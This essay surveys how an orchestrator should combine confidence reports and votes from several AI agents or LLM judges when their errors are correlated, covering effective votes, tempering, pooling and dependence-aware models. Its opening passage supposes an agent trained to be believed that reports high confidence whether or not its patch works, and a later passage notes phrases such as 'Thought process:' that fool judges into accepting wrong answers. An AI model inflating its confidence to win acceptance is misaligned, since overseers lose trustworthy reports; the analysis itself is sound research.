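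Training an agent to be believed could do more lasting damage. In the 200-task log, a report of at least 90% confidence had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose further training rewards the agent whenever the orchestrator accepts a patch, and the orchestrator accepts patches more often when the agent reports high confidence. The agent then earns more reward by reporting high confidence, whether or not the patch works. If it ends up reporting at least 90% for nine tenths of both its working and its failing patches, the ratio falls to one. An orchestrator that still uses the old ratio will raise a 30% prior to 39%, even though the report no longer carries any information about whether the patch works.

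This is an argument from incentives rather than an experimental result. Refitting on new labels would correct the 39% to 30%, but it could not recover the information that the agent's reports used to contain about which patches were good. The reward that Damani and colleagues used would give the agent a reason to keep distinguishing good patches from bad ones in its reports, but only if the reward depends on whether the patch passes the tests rather than on whether the orchestrator accepts it.

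## How much evidence do agents with shared errors provide?

Even an up-to-date observation model describes one agent at a time. When several agents report on the same patch, the orchestrator also has to know how their reports depend on each other. For two reports $z_1$ and $z_2$, the rules of probability give

$$\frac{P(z_1,z_2\mid Y=1)}{P(z_1,z_2\mid Y=0)}=\frac{P(z_1\mid Y=1)}{P(z_1\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P(z_2\mid z_1,Y=1)}{P(z_2\mid z_1,Y=0)}$$

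The last factor is the likelihood ratio of the second report given the first. If the reports are conditionally independent given whether the patch works, this factor equals the second report's likelihood ratio on its own, so the orchestrator can multiply the two reports' individual ratios. If the second agent copies the first, the factor is one, because the first report then determines the second whether or not the patch works.

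Suppose ten agents each return a report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but nine of them have copied the tenth. With a prior of 30%, the correct posterior is 39%, because the copies add no evidence. An orchestrator that multiplies all ten ratios gets a combined ratio of about 58 and a posterior of 96%. This can happen even if the observation model for each agent is perfectly accurate.

### Agreement and dependence

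How often two agents agree is a poor measure of their dependence, because accurate agents often agree simply by both being right. Two agents that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, agree on 82% of them. Two agents that are each right on 60%, with an error correlation of 0.5, agree on only 76%, even though they share far more of their errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. This measure needs at least three options, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

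For yes-or-no verdicts, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the error rates and the correlation between errors. If two agents accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between these errors, then

$$P(\text{both accept}\mid\text{false})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When two agents both accept a claim, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability that both would accept it if it were false. With error rates of 10% and 5%, this probability is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the weaker agent repeats every error of the stronger one. Shared errors can therefore make joint acceptance about ten times weaker as evidence, even if each agent's own error rate stays the same.

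Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without labels by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false, and these contradictions alone established that at least 11% were false. The check can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

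### A ceiling on correlated reports

Suppose $K$ agents each give a patch a score. Every score averages $\mu_1$ if the patch works and $\mu_0$ if it fails, with variance $\sigma^2$. Once the truth is known, any two scores have correlation $\rho$. Taken alone, agent $k$'s score $u_k$ adds this much to the log-odds:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\,(u_k-m),\qquad m=\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}$$

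If the scores are jointly Gaussian, their combined log likelihood ratio is

$$\log\mathrm{LR}=(\mu_1-\mu_0)\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf u-m\mathbf 1)$$

where $\mathbf u$ lists the scores, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has $\sigma^2$ on its diagonal and $\rho\sigma^2$ everywhere else. Each row of $\Sigma$ adds up to $\sigma^2[1+(K-1)\rho]$. Multiplying $\Sigma$ by $\mathbf 1$ therefore just scales $\mathbf 1$ by that amount, and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides by it:

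$$\log\mathrm{LR}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

The orchestrator can add the evidence as if the agents were independent, then divide the total by $1+(K-1)\rho$. The $K$ agents then count as $K/[1+(K-1)\rho]$ independent ones. As $K$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$, so if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.25, a thousand agents provide no more evidence than four independent ones. The limit exists because averaging removes the noise specific to each agent's score but not the noise that all the agents share. Clemen and Winkler published this limit in 1985 for experts with correlated errors.

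The derivation assumes that the agents are equally informative. If they aren't, correlation can help. For example, an agent whose score contains only the shared noise is useless alone, but the orchestrator can subtract its score from another agent's to remove that noise.

Suppose nine agents agree that a patch works, each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the correlation is 0.391. Starting from even odds, an orchestrator that treats the reports as independent multiplies the nine ratios and reaches a posterior of 99.995%, which leaves a 1-in-20,000 chance of error. With the discount, the nine reports count as 2.18. Their combined ratio is $3^{2.18}$, or about 11, which gives a posterior of 92% and a 1-in-12 chance of error. An unlimited number of such agents would raise the posterior only to 94%.

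The formula is only approximate for votes, because votes aren't Gaussian scores and the correlation between pairs of agents doesn't determine how often all nine are wrong together. Suppose each agent is right 75% of the time, whether the patch works or fails, so that each vote has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the chance of error varies from patch to patch following a beta distribution, a unanimous vote has a ratio of about 14 and the posterior is 93%, close to the formula's 92%. But if all nine agents fail together on 11.5% of patches and err independently 15% of the time on the rest, the correlation is the same 0.391, while a unanimous vote has a ratio of only 1.7 and the posterior is 63%.

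Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that with three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail at once. Anyone who wants to know that rate has to measure it directly.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges were language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli took their majority label as the truth. Disagreement among the people was low for a third of the pairs, medium for a third and high for a third.

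The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. Their average error correlation gives 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that unanimous verdicts from independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

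The effective-votes formula comes close to the observed figure for this panel. If the three labels were equally common and errors were split equally between the two wrong ones, 2.18 votes at the judges' average accuracy would make a unanimous verdict right about 92% of the time. The formula may be less accurate for another panel, because judges with the same average correlation could have more failures in common.

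Judges might err on the same items simply because those items are hard. To test this, Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error patterns as the real ones, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The simulated majority was right 94% of the time, but the real majority was right only 72%. Difficulty explained 6.8% of this 22-point gap when divided into three levels, and 13.5% when divided into ten. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

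Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard, so difficulty may explain more than this. But the judges also shared a bias. On the items that all nine got wrong, 51% of the wrong verdicts were "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of all items. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. In any case, shared difficulty counts as dependence for an orchestrator that can't tell which items are hard.

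Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Accuracy-weighted vote | Best judge | Independent judges (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
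| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The Dawid–Skene method, which learns error rates from the pattern of agreement, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real majority vote and that of independent judges. Weighting votes by accuracy, which requires labels, did no better. Setting the weights from the measured correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. The best single judge matched or beat the panel everywhere, though a developer needs labels to identify that judge.

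Changing the prompt wording, the label order or the randomness of the answers barely affected the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Five judges supplied 1.96 effective votes on average, so increasing the panel from five to nine added little.

Although these methods failed to pick better answers, an orchestrator may still be able to assign a better probability to the answers it has. When the prior is even, dividing the log-odds by a constant doesn't change the panel's verdict, but it can lower the probability from 99.995% to about 92%.

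### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen tested a much larger panel of newer models, 67 from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2% (interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A Gaussian model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. A simpler Gaussian model with a single common factor, tested on random subsets of the panel, was accurate for pairs but predicted only about two fifths of the joint failures for the full panel. Pairwise correlations therefore predict joint failures less well as the panel grows.

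The exact rate of joint failure is uncertain. The best model scored only 83.6% on these problems, although leading models had already scored above 95% on MATH-500 in 2025, so the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers. A faulty answer key would also overstate the rate, by making every model look wrong at once. And 67 wrong answers to an open-ended problem can differ from each other, so an orchestrator might still see disagreement. When models judge whether a patch works, however, there are only two possible verdicts, so models that are all wrong also agree.

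Multiple-choice questions can also hide shared failures. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and found none that every model missed. When the models answered 79 questions from that benchmark without seeing the options, they all missed the same 10. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is almost certain to guess correctly. Models that never all miss the same multiple-choice question may therefore all miss the same open-ended one. However, a panel of five language models graded the open-ended answers, and errors shared by the graders could have affected the result.

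Multiple-choice tests still reveal shared errors in other ways. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They attribute the majority vote's low accuracy to correlated errors. The models' individual accuracies ranged from 58% to 91%, so weak models outvoting strong ones could also explain it. But if models with those accuracies erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, so most of the shortfall must come from dependence between their errors.

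Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study does not report how often this would happen by chance. If the figure is the share of models that answered wrongly and chose the most popular wrong option, it would be fairly high even by chance on questions that only two or three models missed.

Rough numerical estimates test averaging more directly because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which call for estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The researchers measured each error in orders of magnitude and split it into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average.

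For the median model, the average error on each question accounted for 90.6% of the variance. With $\rho=0.906$, the formula treats thirty answers from one model as equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas averaging independent answers that were unbiased on every question would have reduced it by 74–79%.

The thirty answers to a question were almost uncorrelated around the model's own average, but they were centred on the wrong value. A developer who checked only whether repeated samples varied independently would find no problem, even though the average was barely better than a single answer.

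Using different models helped a little. The correlation between answers from two different models was 0.59, so thirty such answers are worth 1.65 independent ones. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only 17% of the error that a model repeats on a question. Fortuna and Bertalanič can't tell whether the rest comes from similar training text, the way the questions were written or something else. Errors in the answer key don't seem to be the main cause, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers barely changed the results. The models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and ran without extended reasoning, so larger reasoning models may benefit more from averaging.

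### Does a shared developer predict shared errors?

Choosing models from different companies may somewhat reduce the dependence between their errors. After controlling for other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that two models on the larger leaderboard agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, the company effect was 2.2 points.

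Accuracy mattered more on that smaller leaderboard. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. This may be because strong models get only the hardest questions wrong, and those may have an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

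Three later studies compared error correlations within and between model families.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, difficult multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

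Mixing families helps in every comparison, but models from different families still share many errors. The largest drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, raises the ceiling only from 2.8 to 3.8 effective votes. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. However, Kohli had only two same-family pairs, so that row of the table is imprecise.

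Gorbett and colleagues found that lower correlation between two models didn't reliably reduce the number of false claims that both accepted. They used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With the first, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With the second, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 0.5% to 29%. Under their formula, joint acceptance also depends on each model's own error rate, so a less correlated partner may be no improvement if it makes more mistakes.

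Other results suggest that model family matters even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't distinguish the correlations of same-family pairs from those of other pairs. When Rozza and colleagues extended their label-free jury to allow for errors shared within groups, including models with a common pre-training lineage, its accuracy fell slightly. Manrique and colleagues found that models clustered by ability rather than company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this is weak evidence about shared errors, because they clustered the models by raw agreement, and two strong models often agree just because both are usually right.

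In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared errors from the text that models write. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than apart. They then removed the effects of response length and character frequency, leaving a measure of how similarly the text was ordered. Across ten benchmarks, pairs whose text was less similar by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often, even after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning.

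The effect was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors after controlling for the compression measure. Two models can therefore give answers that seem different and still fail on the same questions.

These studies disagree more about how much a shared developer matters than about the facts. Errors are already highly correlated between unrelated models, and a shared developer usually raises that correlation slightly. An orchestrator that assumes its agents are independent because they come from different companies will still be badly overconfident. If it measures how much their errors overlap on its own tasks, knowing which company made each agent adds little.

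### Agents that read each other's answers

The correlations so far came from models that worked separately, but communication between agents adds another source of dependence. If a reviewer sees a first agent's verdict before giving its own, the reviewer's report partly repeats evidence that the orchestrator already has. An observation model learned from reviews made without seeing that verdict then overstates how much evidence the reviewer's agreement adds.

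Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how a model responds to an answer proposed by someone else. In over ten million trials with twelve models, they compared the model's answers before and after it saw the proposal. If $q(y)$ is the model's original probability for answer $y$, their formula for its new probability is

$$p(y\mid e)\;\propto\;q(y)^{w}\,e^{\phi(y)}$$

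The term $\phi(y)$ is the support that message $e$ gives to the answer it proposes, and it is zero for every other answer. The exponent $w$ is the weight on the model's prior, and Bayesian updating uses $w=1$. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their priors too little weight.

Models were still more easily persuaded of answers they already found plausible, so shared errors spread more readily than unrelated ones. Suppose a first agent is wrong 20% of the time, and a second agent adopts 30% of the wrong answers it finds implausible but 70% of those it was already inclined to give. The second agent then adopts a wrong answer on 6% of questions if it finds all the first agent's errors implausible, and on 14% if it was already inclined to make them all. Kawada and Kellis call this correlated-error amplification and prove that it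 occurs whenever a model is more likely to adopt wrong answers it already favours.

Having the second agent check the proposal doesn't necessarily prevent this. On logic problems whose answers had to satisfy a list of constraints, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when they had to solve the problem themselves. A reviewer's ability to spot errors in a separate test may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will resist them in use.

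Repeating a message also affects the model's confidence. Suppose a model starts at even odds between two answers, has $w=0.5$, and moves to 75% after one message. Under the formula, an exact copy of that message moves it to 84%, and more copies would push it toward 90%. A Bayesian reader who recognized the copies would stay at 75%. The model's confidence rises more slowly than if it treated each copy as independent evidence, but it still rises without new information.

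Debate between agents can therefore produce agreement without improving accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of five copies of the same model see each other's Fermi estimates and revise their own twice. The typical spread of the estimates within a team fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents ended with exactly the same number on half or more of the questions. But the question-specific error shared by all of a model's answers changed by less than 1% in the median model.

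In a second set of runs, some agents revised their estimates while seeing only their own previous answer. Their accuracy improved at least as much as that of the agents that saw their teammates' answers, but their estimates spread further apart instead of converging. Revising therefore seems to explain the small gain in accuracy, while reading the other answers seems to explain the agreement. An orchestrator that counted five matching estimates after a debate as five votes would become much more confident, even though the estimates were hardly more accurate than before the debate.

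## Can overcounted evidence be corrected?

When agents share errors, multiplying their likelihood ratios makes the orchestrator overconfident. The simplest remedy is tempering, which multiplies each log likelihood ratio by a factor below one before adding it to the total.

### Where the exponent comes from

Two branches of statistics use such an exponent, although Bayes' rule doesn't contain one. One is composite likelihood, in which a statistician who can't specify the joint probability of all the data multiplies the likelihoods of its parts as if they were independent. The product often favours the right answer but overstates how strongly the data support it, and an exponent can reduce that strength. Papamarkou and colleagues describe their orchestrator's update in terms of composite likelihood.

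The other branch is generalised Bayes. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with a loss $l(\theta,x)$, which measures how badly a candidate answer $\theta$ fits an observation $x$. They update the prior $\pi(\theta)$ with

$$\pi(\theta\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{-w\,l(\theta,x)}\,\pi(\theta)$$

Bissiri and colleagues derive this form from the requirement that updating on two observations in sequence must give the same result as updating on both at once. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, $w$ is the tempering exponent. At $w=1$ the formula is ordinary Bayes, at $w=0$ the data have no effect, and above 1 the data count for more than under Bayes' rule. The theory doesn't fix $w$. They describe several ways to choose it, such as deciding how many observations the prior should count as or matching the posterior's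 intervals to conventional confidence intervals, but don't favour any one.

It is debatable whether the result is still a belief. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that the result is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is the negative log-likelihood of some probability model, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, they regard the result as a decision rule whose exponent needs calibration.

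A tempered report on a pass/fail question can always meet this condition, but meeting it guarantees little. In the 200-task log, an exponent of 0.5 changes the ratio for a confident report from 1.5 to 1.22 and the ratio for a less confident one from 0.5 to 0.71. These ratios would be correct for a hypothetical agent that reports high confidence on 69% of working patches and 57% of failing ones. Tempering in effect replaces the real agent with this less informative one, so the posterior is right only if the real reports add as little evidence as the hypothetical agent's would.

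For equally correlated Gaussian scores, the exponent $1/[1+(K-1)\rho]$ gives the exact posterior, as the derivation of effective votes showed. The exponent depends on the number of reports, $K$. The table uses $\rho = 0.391$, the correlation from Kohli's panel of nine judges.

| Number of reports | Correct exponent | Effective votes | Votes counted if the exponent stays at 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
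| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.44 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 2.43 | 7.27 |

With an exponent tuned on panels of nine, two reports would count as less than half a vote and thirty as more than seven votes. Vazhentsev and colleagues prove that adding a constant offset doesn't solve this, because under their assumptions no single scale and offset is right for two different numbers of reports.

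Earlier reports must therefore lose weight as new ones arrive. An orchestrator can do this by storing the untempered sum of the log likelihood ratios and applying the current exponent to the whole sum after each new report. With a correlation of 0.391, the second report adds 0.44 of a vote and the ninth adds 0.04.

A developer can also try several exponents on labelled tasks that were not used to fit the observation models, and keep the one that gives the best log loss or Brier score. This requires no estimate of the correlation, but the tasks must resemble future ones in the number and mix of reports. The chosen exponent compensates for bad likelihoods as well as dependence, so we can't tell from Murphy's best exponents, none above 0.35, how much of his evidence was repeated. It also reflects average conditions, so if agents make the same mistakes about security bugs but independent ones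 about everything else, a single exponent will discount their reports too little on security bugs and too much elsewhere.

### Exponents from past performance

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting each agent's exponent from its record. Agent $i$'s cumulative log loss is

$$L_i=\sum_{s}-\log q_i(y_s\mid z_s)$$

where the sum covers the past tasks on which the orchestrator queried the agent, and $q_i(y_s\mid z_s)$ is the probability that the agent's fitted model gave to the outcome that occurred. The exponents are then

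$$\alpha_i=\alpha_{\max}\,\frac{e^{-\beta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta L_j}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply the weights respond to past losses and $\alpha_{\max}$ is the total to divide among the agents.

This rule does not measure dependence. Suppose agents A and C are equally good and conditionally independent, and B is an exact copy of A. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the answer it gives, the prior is 50%, and all three agents have the same past loss. If A and C are the only agents, setting $\alpha_{\max}$ to 2 gives each an exponent of 1, which is correct for independent reports. When B is included, each agent's exponent falls to two thirds.

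| Reports | Posterior with three separate agents | Posterior after merging A and B |
|---|---|---|
| All say the patch works | 90% | 90% |
| A and B say it works, C says it fails | 68% | 50% |
| A and B say it fails, C says it works | 32% | 50% |

The copy gives A's opinion double weight whenever C disagrees. If nine identical agents said the patch works and C said it fails, the posterior would be 85%, although the evidence on each side is equally strong. Changing $\beta$ makes no difference, because agents with identical records always have identical losses. The method gets the unanimous case right only because the exponents have a fixed total. When agents are independent, the fixed total undercounts their evidence, so ten who agreed would still produce a posterior of only 90%.

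Cumulative loss also favors agents that are queried less often. Log loss is never negative, so a query can lower an agent's weight but never raise it. A calibrated agent whose reports have a ratio of 3 has an average log loss of 0.56 per task at a base rate of 50%. After 100 queries its total is about 56, while an identical agent with 90 queries has a total of about 51. With $\beta=1$, the agent with fewer queries gets roughly 280 times the weight. Exponential weighting was designed for forecasters who all make a prediction in every round, which makes their totals comparable, but an orchestrator chooses which agent to query.

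Average loss would remove the penalty for being queried often, but it would still depend on which tasks each agent received. On tasks with a 5% success rate, an agent that always reports 5% loses only 0.20 per task. It would look better than the agent that loses 0.56 on even-odds tasks, although its reports contain no evidence. It would be fairer to compare how much agents improve on a base-rate forecast on the same tasks.

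Even then, the rule would discount weak agents twice. If a weak agent's observation model fits well, its likelihood ratios are already close to one, so an independent report from it should have an exponent of 1. Past loss is high both for agents that provide little evidence and for agents whose evidence the observation model overstates, but only the second group needs tempering. Papamarkou and colleagues offer the rule as an example and separately recommend pooling methods that account for dependence.

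### Averaging the reports

A cautious orchestrator could average its agents' probabilities instead of accumulating their evidence. If $q_i$ is agent $i$'s probability for an outcome and the weights $w_i$ add up to one, the linear pool is $\sum_i w_iq_i$. The logarithmic pool is proportional to $\prod_i q_i^{w_i}$, which for a pass/fail question means averaging the log-odds with the same weights.

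The update of Papamarkou and colleagues includes the logarithmic pool as a special case. If the orchestrator queries each agent once and the exponents add up to one, the prior cancels and only the weighted product of the agents' probabilities remains. This counts all the reports together as one effective vote, which is correct when the agents are copies of each other. Multiplying untempered likelihood ratios counts them as $K$ effective votes, which is correct when the reports are conditionally independent.

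Linear and logarithmic pools both combine three reports of 80% into 80%, whether or not any are copies, so agreement between independent reports never raises the result. Averaging also gives a copied report double weight when agents disagree. If an agent and its copy report 80% and another agent reports 20%, the linear pool gives 60% and the logarithmic pool 61%. Both would give 50% if the agent and its copy were counted as one.

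The linear and logarithmic pools differ more when one agent's report is extreme. Reports of 99% and 20% combine to 60% in the linear pool and 83% in the logarithmic pool. A single report of 0% makes the logarithmic pool 0% whatever the other agents report, so one badly calibrated agent can determine the result.

The logarithmic pool fits Bayesian updating better than the linear pool because its result doesn't depend on whether the orchestrator applies new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two agents assign success probabilities of 80% and 20%, and then a test result favours success with a likelihood ratio of 4. The logarithmic pool gives 80% in either order. The linear pool gives 80% if the orchestrator pools first but 72% if it updates each opinion first.

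### A joint model of the votes

Tempering and pooling adjust the weight of reports without modelling how the reports depend on each other. With enough labelled tasks, an orchestrator could record how often each combination of reports occurs for working patches and for failing ones. This needs no assumption about dependence, but it does need a lot of data. Nine yes-or-no agents can produce 512 combinations, most of which would be rare or absent in a log of a few hundred tasks.

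Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, reduce the number of unknowns by modelling only pairs of agents. An Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnetism, gives the probability of a set of votes $J$ as

$$P(J\mid Y=y)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Bigr)$$

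Here $J_j$ is 1 if agent $j$ votes yes and 0 otherwise, $h_j^{(y)}$ reflects how readily agent $j$ votes yes under outcome $y$, and the coupling $W_{jk}^{(y)}$ reflects how strongly yes votes from agents $j$ and $k$ go together under that outcome. For nine agents, the model needs 45 parameters per outcome instead of 511.

The posterior log-odds are still a weighted sum of the votes if the couplings are the same for both outcomes, but if the couplings differ, agreement is itself evidence. Suppose two agents each vote yes half the time whether or not a patch works, but they always agree about working patches and agree about only half of the failing ones. Each vote alone has a likelihood ratio of one, and raising it to any exponent leaves it at one. Agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the patch working, and disagreement rules out success.

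Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding agents doesn't always correct the errors of a method that assumes independence. In one of their constructions, every agent is better than chance, but sometimes nearly all of them vote the wrong way. As the number of agents grows, the correct joint model's error rate falls to zero, but the independence method's does not. The researchers chose the pattern of shared errors, so this result shows what can happen in principle.

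They then tested the models on real votes from six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Couplings depend on the truth | Same couplings for both outcomes | Weighted vote | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
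| Relevance | 90 | 88 | 82 | 80 |
| Toxicity | 79 | 77 | 72 | 69 |
| Summaries | 68 | 64 | 61 | 60 |

The fitting used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task. It improved accuracy by 7 to 8 percentage points over weighted voting, a larger gain than Kohli got from reweighting nine judges, though on different tasks. These accuracy gains don't establish that the posteriors are calibrated. Balasubramanian and colleagues have not yet proved that their approximate fitting procedure finds the right parameters, and they suggest checking calibration on a small labelled set.

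### Groups and hidden factors

When dependence between classifiers comes from a few common causes, a statistical model can represent those causes instead of modeling every pair of classifiers separately. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) assumes that classifiers fall into groups. Each group has its own hidden yes-or-no variable, and the classifiers in it depend on the truth only through that variable. Three agents that read the same faulty summary of a bug would form such a group.

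Jaffe and colleagues' method finds the groups without labels. If four agents are conditionally independent, the covariances $r$ between their votes satisfy $r_{12}r_{34}=r_{14}r_{32}$. Suppose every covariance is 0.0525 except the one between agents 1 and 2, which is 0.15. The left side is then 0.0079 and the right side 0.0028, which suggests that agents 1 and 2 share a source. The method adds up such differences over many sets of four and clusters the agents by the totals. It then applies a method for independent observers twice, first to estimate each group's hidden source and then to combine the sources.

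They tested this on three datasets from a competition to detect cancer mutations, each with more than 100,000 cases and about a hundred classifiers. The table shows the average of the two classes' error rates, in per cent.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Independence method | Independence method with true accuracies | Group model | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
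| S2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| S3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The method that assumes independence had no less error when it was given every classifier's true accuracy, but modelling the groups did reduce error. Knowing exactly how reliable each agent is can therefore leave most of the overcounting uncorrected. In simulations with 20 classifiers and 10,000 cases, the group model came close to the best possible accuracy when up to six classifiers shared a source. With larger groups, it failed to identify the group and became less accurate.

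If every agent responds to the same hidden source, unlabelled votes don't show whether the agents are tracking that source or the truth. Balasubramanian and colleagues also doubt that language models can be divided into separate groups, because the models' training data, architectures and prompts overlap in many ways. Kohli's results support this doubt, since each of the three most correlated pairs of judges combined models from different families.

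*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows hidden factors to affect all the judges. A judge's score may depend on the quality of a response and on confounders, which are influences such as length or style that many judges share. CARE splits the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix into two parts, one for direct links between particular judges and one for the effects of a few hidden factors. The version for continuous scores treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they reflect it.

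That step requires an assumption that can't be confirmed from the scores. If length influenced the judges more than quality did, CARE would return a measure of length and treat quality as the bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when there is doubt, so the method may still need some labels.

They tested CARE on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 judges, all small models with at most 14 billion parameters. Their headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with majority voting on UltraFeedback, a set of rated responses. CARE's average error there was 0.623, compared with 0.851 for majority voting. It was 8% lower than the error of the best competing method, which was 0.680. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores.

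One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of the six classification and preference datasets, but which version was best varied between datasets. On SHP, which contains human preferences between online answers, the version for discrete judgements was right 69.5% of the time. The version for continuous scores was right 54.3% of the time, less often than the majority vote (62.6%). Without labelled data to test them on, a developer wouldn't know which version to use.

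CARE can also correct some mistakes that most judges make. Zhao and colleagues gave judges wrong answers containing phrases that tend to fool them. With the phrase "Thought process:", the majority vote accepted 67% of the wrong answers and CARE accepted none. With "Solution", CARE still accepted 37%, compared with 56% for the majority vote.

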